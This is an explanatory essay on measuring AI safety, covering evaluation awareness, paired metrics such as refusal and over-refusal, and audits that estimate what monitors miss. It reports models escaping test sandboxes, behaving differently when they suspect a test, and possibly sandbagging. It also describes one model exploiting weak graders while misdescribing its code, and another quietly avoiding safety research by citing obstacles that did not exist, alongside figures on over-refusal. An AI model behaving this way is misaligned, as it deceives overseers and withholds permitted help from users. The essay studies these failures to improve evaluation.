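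Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect from this activity whether the model is processing a test. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts in ways that pushed models' own answers below chance, yet their probes still scored above 98%. A model can therefore carry the information internally even when its answers don't reveal it. But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, and the probe, like the models, may have learned to recognise layout.

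Anthropic tries to close that gap by checking whether recognising a test affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of a safety audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of recognition connect to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures exclude tests that a model recognised but didn't act on recognising. They also depend on the judge correctly linking a pattern inside the model to a decision, which is harder than finding the pattern.

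Researchers who assume a model is unaware of a test whenever it doesn't mention one can badly underestimate how often it misbehaves when unaware. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 tests but says so in only 20, and it misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In the 80 runs where it says nothing, its misbehaviour rate will be about 3.3%, because it recognised the test in 60 of them. A researcher who treats all 80 as unaware might then estimate that the model misbehaves about 3% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, instead of 10%.

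Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Better behaviour and more suspicion

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, misbehaved much less in safety tests than earlier models, and it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. To find out whether the remarks and the good behaviour were connected, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns that had grown stronger during training, found some that responded to fake or suspicious content, and weakened these during the tests.

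According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that summarises the analysis, stated suspicion fell from 80% of runs to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the original 0% misbehaviour rate depended partly on the model's suspicion.

The experiment doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it felt watched. A pattern that responds to fake content may also help a model notice a fraudulent email or a dishonest request, so weakening it could make the model less careful in general. Weakening unrelated patterns for comparison can't rule this out, because the same pattern may serve both purposes. Even with the patterns weakened, the model did not misbehave in at least 91% of runs. It may still have suspected a test in some of these runs, but most of its good behaviour did not depend on the weakened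 patterns.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, met the same difficulty when they trained o3 to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% of runs to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. After the training, the model also said more often that it was in a test. Longterm Wiki puts the increase at 2.3% to 4.5%.

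Stated awareness cannot explain most of that improvement. If both pairs of figures describe the same runs, the model stated its suspicion in only 4.5% of them. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those, stated suspicion could account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points. Unspoken awareness could explain more, but nobody knows how common it was. There was reason to take it seriously, because the researchers had shown that recognising a test caused o3 to change its behaviour.

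OpenAI later traced o3's statements about being tested to a stage of training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. During that stage, the share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. The increase also appeared in tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain it. Developers may therefore make their safety tests less reliable while training a model for other purposes.

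The same work tracked *metagaming*, a broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. This habit changed in different ways between a late stage of o3's capabilities training and the released version.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
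| Deliberately answering badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The improvement on the log test looks enormous, but OpenAI wrote that it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for honest reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the graders. In the other test, where the model learned that a high score would block its release, misbehaviour rose along with metagaming. This is the opposite of what would be expected if recognising a test always made a model behave better.

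Newer models show even more evaluation awareness. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

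Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results for the model in more than 1,800 scenarios. These ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and according to Anthropic this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

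A comparison with Opus 5.5 makes it less likely that suspicion produced the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1, although the two had almost the same awareness score in Anthropic's audits (36% and 35%). Something other than how often the models recognise tests must explain the gap, unless they recognised the sandbox test at very different rates, which is possible because the audits were a different test.

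### What a change of wording does

Companies test their own models with methods that outsiders often can't repeat. With open models, researchers can run a simpler experiment in which they make the same request each time and change only how they describe the situation. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in several versions. They presented the request as hypothetical in one version, told the model that the situation was real in another, and told it that a grader would assess the answer in a third.

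On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, which fits the idea that models behave better when observed. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. Both additions to the prompt may simply have made the request sound more serious. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes test scores as optimistic, meaning that they overstate how safely a model will behave in use. These averages don't support that as a general rule, since the models complied less often when the prompt said the situation was real than when they received the plain request.

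Calling the request hypothetical made some models comply more often. Compliance by Alibaba's Qwen2 7B rose by 30 percentage points. Of the 140 combinations of model and wording, 21 showed a statistically significant change when a language model judged the answers, but only one did when the researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases.

A fall in refusals does not necessarily mean more harm. When 2,587 requests were described as hypothetical, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but its compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Ambiguous answers accounted for most of the change, so a developer who published only the refusal rate would report a loss of safety when the replies had mostly become vaguer.

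Nayan and colleagues also checked whether the different measures of awareness agree. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at telling tests from real use tended to be less resistant to the wording of harmful requests (−0.79). A developer therefore can't use how often a model states that it may be in a test as a guide to what it represents internally or how much its behaviour would change. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and many were far smaller, so larger systems may show a different pattern.

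### Claude Fable 5.2 and a single sentence

In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a much stronger effect in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the model is not supposed to take. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

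The post took a couple of days to produce, and its author calls the findings very tentative. The comparison tested one added sentence in one environment, which was chosen because Fable 5.2 cheated there. Testing was expensive, so the author picked the wording change that had been most revealing in earlier work. After a reader's comment, the author withdrew the original title, which had called the model very paranoid, because that claim was no longer clearly true.

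Fable 5.2 had cheated very little on a wider set of honeypots by the same author. Its cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment and averaged about 10%, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. The automatic grader was right about the few cases it recorded, although they first looked like grading mistakes because Fable's explanations of its work seemed innocent. Those explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A reviewer who trusted the explanations would have dropped these cases and published an even lower rate.

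The author then tested Fable 5.2 on an ordinary coding task that had known grading flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, and the model exploited them. The author concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that only its use of certain recognisable exploits has dropped sharply.

Another test gives some support to that comparison. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models chased a score instead of doing the task in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both did so 4.1% of the time, so Fable did not have the threefold advantage it had on the honeypots. xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI had seen growing signs of evaluation awareness, had the lowest rate, 0.8%. This does not prove that awareness lowered the rate, but a reader of the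 table cannot tell how much the rate depends on the model recognising the 25 scenarios.

### Models that did worse in the test

The most direct comparison between a test and real use found that models did worse in the test, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in the laboratory than on the road. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six OpenAI models working as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools instead of just answering questions. A run counted as a success if the agent responded properly to the warnings, restrictions or obstacles it met along the way.

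Researchers compared a safety test called "Respect warnings" with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in production. The news site Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A developer who relied on the test would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings during real work.

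The models stated in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. But when Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. The rate rose substantially when they told the agent the evaluation's correct purpose and fell substantially when they told it a false one.

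The same pattern appeared when the models guessed the test's purpose themselves. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of runs where they guessed that it was about prompt injection. The mistake is understandable because genuine warnings can appear in the same files and web pages where attackers hide instructions. A model that mistakes a warning for an injection will ignore the warning to be safe, and fail the test.

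Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. The success rate across all test runs was 46.1%, and it would have been about 15 points higher if every run had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess. That difference is larger than the smallest gap between test and production but less than half of the largest. The 15-point estimate may also be too high, because the tasks in which models guessed correctly may have been easier. Hsu and Arnesen warn that their matching of test cases to production cases is approximate, and that six models from one company are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The deliberate changes to the stated purpose are stronger evidence because they varied the purpose while keeping the task the same.

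Their result also suggests another reading of the Fable 5.2 experiment. The added sentence described the setting as a benchmark that measured behaviour, which is close to naming the purpose of the test. Cheating may have fallen because the sentence revealed what the graders were looking for, and a sentence that mentioned only a benchmark might have had less effect. Nobody can tell from the published comparison, because both pieces of information were added together.

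A model can also misbehave in a test because it believes the researchers want to see misbehaviour. Many safety scenarios contain an obvious opportunity for wrongdoing, such as a private email that could be used for blackmail. A model that has read a lot of fiction and AI safety research might treat the scenario as a story and play the villain. In a related example from OpenAI, a model correctly recognises that its alignment is being tested but wrongly decides that it will be rewarded for always following instructions, including dangerous ones. The higher compliance with hypothetical requests in some open models also fits this explanation, though those models may just have thought that a hypothetical answer could do no harm.

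If a model misbehaves only when it believes that nothing is real, its test score overstates the danger, provided the model can tell fiction from reality. In the production cases that Hsu and Arnesen examined, some models mistook real work for an evaluation more than a fifth of the time. Those cases were unusual because each involved a warning or an obstacle of the kind that tests often contain. In a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations. But mistakes often do damage in moments that resemble a safety test, so a model that treats those moments as fiction could cause real harm.

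### How recognition shifts a score

A short calculation shows when a test will be too optimistic and when it will be too pessimistic. Let t be the share of test runs in which a model believes that it is in a test, and u the share of production runs in which it wrongly believes so. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate A when it believes this and at a rate B when it doesn't, and that the tasks are otherwise alike. Then

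test rate = tA + (1 − t)B

production rate = uA + (1 − u)B

Subtracting the second from the first gives

test rate − production rate = (t − u)(A − B)

Models usually suspect a test more often during tests than in production, so t is larger than u. The direction of the error then depends only on whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse. The results below use t = 80% and u = 10%.

| Effect of suspicion | A | B | Test rate | Production rate |
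|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaves better | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| No effect | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model behaves worse | 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 1.9% |

The difference also disappears if t equals u, and developers can work towards this by making tests harder to tell from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulated production conversations come much closer to real use in this respect than traditional tests do.

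A model's value of A varies because its behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, the success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model guessed the purpose correctly and 22.8% in runs where it made the injection guess. If half the runs in a test led to each guess, the success rate would be about 42%. If the designers then rewrote the instructions so that 90% of runs led to the correct guess, and the guesses caused the difference in success, the rate would rise to about 57%. The developer could publish a 15-point improvement in safety although the model's behaviour in production had not changed.

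In tests of dangerous abilities, a poor performance looks safe. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly for a while, to be released or to face less monitoring. A model could also score badly because it was reluctant to help with something dishonest. The Volkswagen software improved the car's performance on the rollers, while a sandbagging model would reduce its own, but in both cases the regulator would see a figure that was too low.

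A biased test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in production. This won't hold for every pair of models when the gaps between test and production differ as much as they did here. If the model with the smallest gap had succeeded in 50% of test runs and the one with the largest gap in 40%, their success rates in production would have been 60.2% and 77.4%, reversing their order.

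If a model misbehaves less when it suspects a test, a developer can estimate how high its misbehaviour rate might be when it is unaware. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so its rate when unaware is the observed rate divided by (1 − t), where t is the share of tests it recognises. If it recognises 43% of tests, an observed rate of 3% could conceal a rate of up to 5.3%. If it recognises 90%, the hidden rate could be up to 30%. cheema complains that Anthropic published a measure of how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but gave little or no estimate of how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the company's safety figures upwards or downwards.

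Clean records weaken in the same way. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, only the unrecognised runs count as evidence about production, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − t))

With t at 90%, 300 clean runs count as only 30, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. Developers can easily underestimate t, and so set the bound too low, because it has to include tests that the system recognises without saying so. In the extreme case, Volkswagen's software recognised the standard laboratory test every time, so t was 100%, and no number of passed tests could put a bound on what the cars emitted on the road.

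## Paired metrics that expose a false improvement

A *paired metric* is a second measure chosen to get worse when someone improves the first in the wrong way. For example, a hospital can shorten its patients' average stay by treating them better or by sending them home too early. If patients leave too early, more of them come back, so a manager who also tracks readmissions can tell the difference.

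Finding a paired metric starts with identifying the easiest way to improve the original metric without making anything safer. The second metric should get worse when someone takes that shortcut, but not when safety really improves, or the pair will penalise good work.

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, recommended pairing metrics in his 1983 book *High Output Management*. He compared managers to cyclists, who tend to steer towards whatever they are looking at. A manager who watches stock levels will push them down, perhaps until the company can't fill its orders. Grove advised counting shortages as well, so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured" (quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove*, 2016). According to the excerpts in *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY*, he also advised pairing counts of office work with measures of its quality.

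People who work on improving health care call the second metric in a pair a *balancing measure*. *Model for Improvement*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, pairs length of stay with readmissions, and patients' time on a ventilator after surgery with how often doctors have to put the breathing tube back in.

A balancing measure can reveal a harm, but it doesn't show whether the benefit justifies that harm. Suppose 1,000 patients stay in hospital for five days on average, and 10% of them return for another seven days. Together they use 5,700 bed-days. The hospital then cuts the average first stay to four days, and readmissions rise to 16%. The total falls by 580 bed-days to 5,120, but 60 more patients become ill enough to come back. Judged by length of stay alone, the change would appear to save 1,000 bed-days and harm no one.

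### A model that refuses everything

AI developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to refuse every request, but that would also raise the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests the model refuses, to 100%.

The table compares three invented models. Its last two columns assume 100,000 real requests, of which 1% are harmful.

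| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered, per 100,000 | Harmless requests refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99,000 |
| B | 98% | 20% | 20 | 19,800 |
| C | 95% | 2% | 50 | 1,980 |

Model A performs best on harmful requests and Model C worst, but the order reverses for over-refusal. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. Model C does the least damage overall if answering the harmful request is up to 594 times worse, and Model B does the least if it is between 594 and 3,960 times worse. Above 3,960, refusing every request does the least damage. A developer might reasonably accept Model C for questions about tax and Model A for questions about nerve gas.

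Wrongful refusals can themselves be dangerous. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack. He was writing on the blog of Cisco, which sells security products, but the point does not depend on whose products the teams use.

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically in 2023, when Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. A year later, Cui and colleagues used language models to produce OR-Bench, which has 80,000 seemingly dangerous but harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. The tested models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of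 nearly 0.9. Much of the apparent difference in safety between those models may therefore have been a difference in general reluctance to answer. The models are now out of date, but developers still use the same pair of measures.

### Wrongful refusals in recent system cards

By late 2025, Anthropic's score for safely handling harmful requests had little room left to improve. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of them safely, and that its refusal rate on harmless requests was more informative. That rate was 0.23%, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

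Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives both figures for several models. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests where the model's answer did not help with the harm. Anthropic tested the models through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and as configured on its chat site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

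| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 had the best over-refusal rate, 0%, and the worst harmless response rate. A developer who published only the over-refusal rate would have reported a success, even though the model helped with 5.33% of harmful requests. The system prompt cut that share to 0.47%, but the model then refused 0.34% of harmless requests.

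Reading the two metrics together can also help distinguish a real improvement from a trade-off. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both, so greater caution alone can't explain its higher harmless response rate. Sonnet 5 helped with fewer harmful requests than Opus 5 but refused more harmless ones. If 1% of requests on these sensitive topics were harmful, Sonnet 5 would wrongly refuse about 160 more requests for each harmful answer it avoided. Anthropic found a similar trade-off when it tested Sonnet 5 on hacking tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

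Both measures depend on where the developer draws the line between harmful and harmless answers. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many answers for such details, even answers that discouraged drug use. A public health worker might consider some of those answers the safest available.

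### Refusals outside the test

The over-refusal rates in these cards omit one of the biggest sources of blocked requests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), reported very low over-refusal rates. But Anthropic also put extra *classifiers* around the model, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The card's over-refusal rates don't include these blocks because they describe the model without the classifiers.

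thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the share of ordinary queries that triggered the safeguards at something like 5%. That is a rough figure for a different mix of requests, and a user whose request triggers a classifier still gets an answer, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.01% in the table. But the gap is wide enough to show that a paired metric has to cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. The fallbacks also confused outside testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so anyone who ran it was at least partly measuring the weaker model.

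Anthropic defended the broad block by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which amounts to choosing Model A for one subject. In August 2026 it announced that new classifiers had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. That figure also needs to be paired with a miss rate, because switching the classifiers off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research, but did not publish how many the old and new versions missed.

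The September card gives better evidence about hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a test of harmful requests, and they blocked far fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5's did. The drop in false alarms therefore did not come from letting through more of the harmful requests in that test.

### Spending an error budget

An online service whose software never changes is like a model that refuses everything. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* attributes most outages to some kind of change, so a team can avoid most of them by never changing its software. But the service would then never get better, and security holes would stay open.

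In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) describe how Google handles this with a *service level objective*, a numerical target for how often a service should work. For most services they favour a target such as 99.99% over 100%, because users can't tell the difference. The remaining 0.01% is the *error budget*, about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter.

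*Google SRE Book*, a set of notes on Google's handbook for reliability engineers, explains that teams spend this budget on the risks of new launches. If each faulty release takes the service down for four minutes, the budget allows three in a quarter. If the team first tries each release on 1% of users and catches the fault there, the same four minutes use only 2.4 seconds of the budget. The budget therefore gives teams a reason to make releases safer as well as to make fewer of them. Google checks progress against its quarterly targets weekly or even daily, according to its *Embracing Risk*, so a team can slow down before the budget runs out.

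An error budget suits failures that people can tolerate, such as a search page that fails to load. Google notes that in safety-critical systems, the definition of the product usually includes the acceptable level of risk. A hospital should not take reckless risks because it has had few deaths that year.

### The lock service that rarely failed

Exceeding a reliability target can itself be dangerous. Burrows (2006) described Chubby, a Google service that helps large groups of computers coordinate, for example by letting only one change a file at a time. Several copies of Chubby each served tens of thousands of client programs at once.

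Chubby's global version failed so rarely that other teams began to build services as if it never would. When it did go down, those services failed too, and users noticed. The uptime figure was accurate, but each quarter without an outage encouraged more teams to rely on Chubby without a backup. *Why Google Crashes their own Service* explains that the engineers who ran Chubby could not rewrite other teams' code, so they decided to take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not already used up its allowed downtime.

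In that article's invented figures, Chubby has an uptime target of 99.995% and has been up 99.9999% of the time. Over 90 days, the target allows about six and a half minutes of downtime, and Chubby has been down for eight seconds. The engineers can therefore switch it off for about six minutes and still meet the target.

Chubby's uptime is more useful when paired with the share of dependent services that keep working without it. Nobody can observe that share while Chubby is running, so a planned outage also measures it. The outage causes some disruption, but the engineers choose the time, keep it short and can turn Chubby back on. This method would be unacceptable if an interruption of a few minutes could kill someone.

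### Other useful pairs

The same method produces partners for several common safety metrics.

| Metric | Cheapest false improvement | Paired metric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Discourage staff from reporting | Number of near-miss reports |
| Number of alerts from a monitor | Make the monitor less sensitive | Measured sensitivity |
| Number of software releases | Skip the testing | Share of releases that cause a failure |

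Measuring sensitivity takes a separate test. The other two pairs are easier to collect but also easier to distort.

### How pairs fail

Incident counts and near-miss reports often come from the same people. Suppose a site records ten incidents and 100 near misses in one month, then five and 50 in the next. The hazards may have halved, or staff may be reporting half as much. If near-miss reports stay at 100 while incidents fall to five, staff are probably still reporting, though a supervisor may have relabelled five incidents as near misses.

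A developer who writes both sets of test requests can also improve both scores by relabelling requests, without changing the model. Suppose Model C answered 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. If the developer then relabels 30 of the 50 answered requests as harmless and moves them to the other set, the share of harmful requests refused rises from 95% to 97.9%, and the over-refusal rate falls from 2% to 1.9%.

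Some relabelling is legitimate because test sets contain mistakes, but readers need to know when a test has changed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% on claude.ai, the lowest of four models. In the September card, its rate was 99.54%, the highest of four. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations, and nothing suggests that it changed them to flatter a model. But it ran most of the tests itself, so outsiders can't easily check what caused the jump.

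People can also game both measures at once. A software team that makes 100 releases, ten of which cause failures, could add 100 trivial releases. Its release count would double and its failure rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but users would suffer the same ten failures. Tracking the total number of failures would expose this.

For AI models, a vague and useless answer can have the same effect. It doesn't help anyone do harm, and a grader who looks only for open refusals won't count it as a refusal. A model that answered everything this way could get a perfect score on both measures. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a smaller scale when people asked for help with AI safety research. It overcomplicated simple tasks, cited obstacles that did not exist and quietly ignored requests, when it should have said openly that it would not help.

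In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research scenarios and 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. Harder safety tasks may explain some of the difference. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research to deceive users, and thought training for safe behaviour might have accidentally rewarded quiet avoidance. It also found a grader that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones.

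Developers can hide refusals too. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give weaker help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that invisible safeguards could be narrower because they would be harder to probe. After protests, it reversed the decision within 48 hours, thezvi reports. Under the original plan, a user who got a deliberately weakened answer would not have seen a refusal to complain about. A third measure, the quality of answers to harmless requests, can reveal hidden refusals of either kind.

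Another problem is deciding what counts as an acceptable result after seeing it. If a hospital's readmissions rise from 20 in 200 patients to 28 in 200, a manager can say that a rise of four percentage points is acceptable, or that it is not statistically significant. The second claim is true, but samples this small would miss a real increase of that size about three times in four. The hospital should set the largest acceptable rise and the number of patients to include before it starts shortening stays.

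### When one score replaces two

A single score makes models easier to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. One of the five, developed by Artificial Analysis, tests whether models still refuse harmful requests that use common tricks. An advantage of an outside index is that a model's developer does not write the questions or grade the answers.

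But a composite score can hide a bad component. Suppose a score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. Model A from the earlier table gets 50, Model B gets 89 and Model C gets 96.5, so the average ranks the model that refuses everything last. But a Model D that answers every harmless request and refuses only 80% of harmful ones would get 90, ahead of Model B, although it answers ten times as many harmful requests.

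A geometric mean, the kind of average that the automated researchers at Anthropic had to maximise, gives Model A a score of zero but still ranks Model D above Model B, by 89.4 to 88.5. Because the components are multiplied, a complete failure on one lowers the score much more than a serious but partial failure does. A developer could exclude Model D by setting a minimum for each component before the test, if that included refusing at least 95% of harmful requests.

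Even a simple percentage can combine several measures. Anthropic's harmless response rate, for example, covers 16 kinds of harm. On the API, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.67 percentage points lower than Opus 5's, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. If all 16 kinds count equally, Fable 5.1's rate on those questions must have been more than 13 points lower than Opus 5's.

### Failures that neither measure counts

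A pair of metrics reveals only the trade-off that its designer had in mind. Pairing average length of stay with the readmission rate exposes a hospital that sends patients home too early, but a patient who dies at home is never readmitted. If early discharge killed some patients before they could return, the average stay would fall and the readmission rate might look better as well. The hospital would have to follow up with patients after discharge or check death records to detect these deaths.

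Fable 5.1's results on suicide and self-harm show a similar gap. On the API, it responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single risky messages and refused none of the harmless ones. But when a simulated user wrote several messages, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. Among other faults, it sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, even while discouraging it. The system prompt on claude.ai raised the 60% figure to 94%. Neither single-message measure could have revealed the problem, because both covered only the first reply.

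## Independent checks that estimate what was missed

A pair of metrics can expose a bad trade-off, but some failures show up in neither. To estimate how many, someone has to look for failures where the original metric recorded none. For example, a teacher who wonders how many spelling mistakes she overlooks can ask a colleague to reread a few of the essays she marked as faultless. Such an *independent check* gives evidence about the same failures from a source that doesn't share the first metric's incentives or blind spots.

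### Rereading what the monitor passed

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs of an AI model and flags 50 of them. Reviewers confirm that 40 of the 50 are real failures. They then read 1,000 runs picked at random from the 99,950 that the monitor passed, and find three failures. If the sample is typical, the monitor missed about 300 (99,950 × 3/1,000). Its sensitivity is therefore

40 / (40 + 300) ≈ 12%

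and the true failure rate is more than eight times the recorded one.

An estimate based on three failures is rough. The 95% range for the number missed is about 60 to 880, which puts the sensitivity between 4% and 40%. Even at the favourable end, the monitor misses more than half of failures. If the reviewers had found nothing in the 1,000 runs, there could still have been up to 300 missed failures, by the rule of three. Reading 10,000 runs and finding 30 failures would narrow the range to about 200 to 430, but at ten minutes a run it would take one person most of a year, compared with about a month for 1,000 runs.

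Reviewers can learn more in the same hours if the monitor gives each run a suspicion score and they read a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold. They then have to weight each failure by the number of runs it represents. A failure counts as four if they read one in four runs from its group, and as 200 if they read one in 200.

The reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the failures they read, the monitor missed about 600, not 300. If they wrongly flag three harmless runs in every 1,000, all three of their finds could be false alarms. A second reviewer can check for false alarms by rereading just those three runs, but would have to reread the other 997 to find failures that the first reviewer overlooked.

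### Nurses and pharmacists reading charts

Hospitals use a similar audit to find harm that staff did not report. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events (injuries to which medical care contributed) in a random sample of 795 patients from three large US hospitals. The first was voluntary reports by staff. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searched discharge codes for signs of harm. In the third, trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, read patients' charts for *triggers*, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether care had injured the patient, and a physician checked their conclusions.

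The chart reviewers found 354 events and the program found 35. Voluntary reports captured only four, even though all three hospitals had outside funding for safety research and active programmes to encourage reporting.

At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything on file for the sampled patients. Measured against that fuller review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the program 5.8% and voluntary reports none. The 94.9% is probably too high, because the trigger method and the fuller review both relied on written records and would both miss any injury that nobody recorded.

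The less sensitive program was still useful. The published counts for the most severe category, death, list four events under the trigger method and four under the program. A hospital that abandoned the program because of its 5.8% sensitivity might have missed half of these events.

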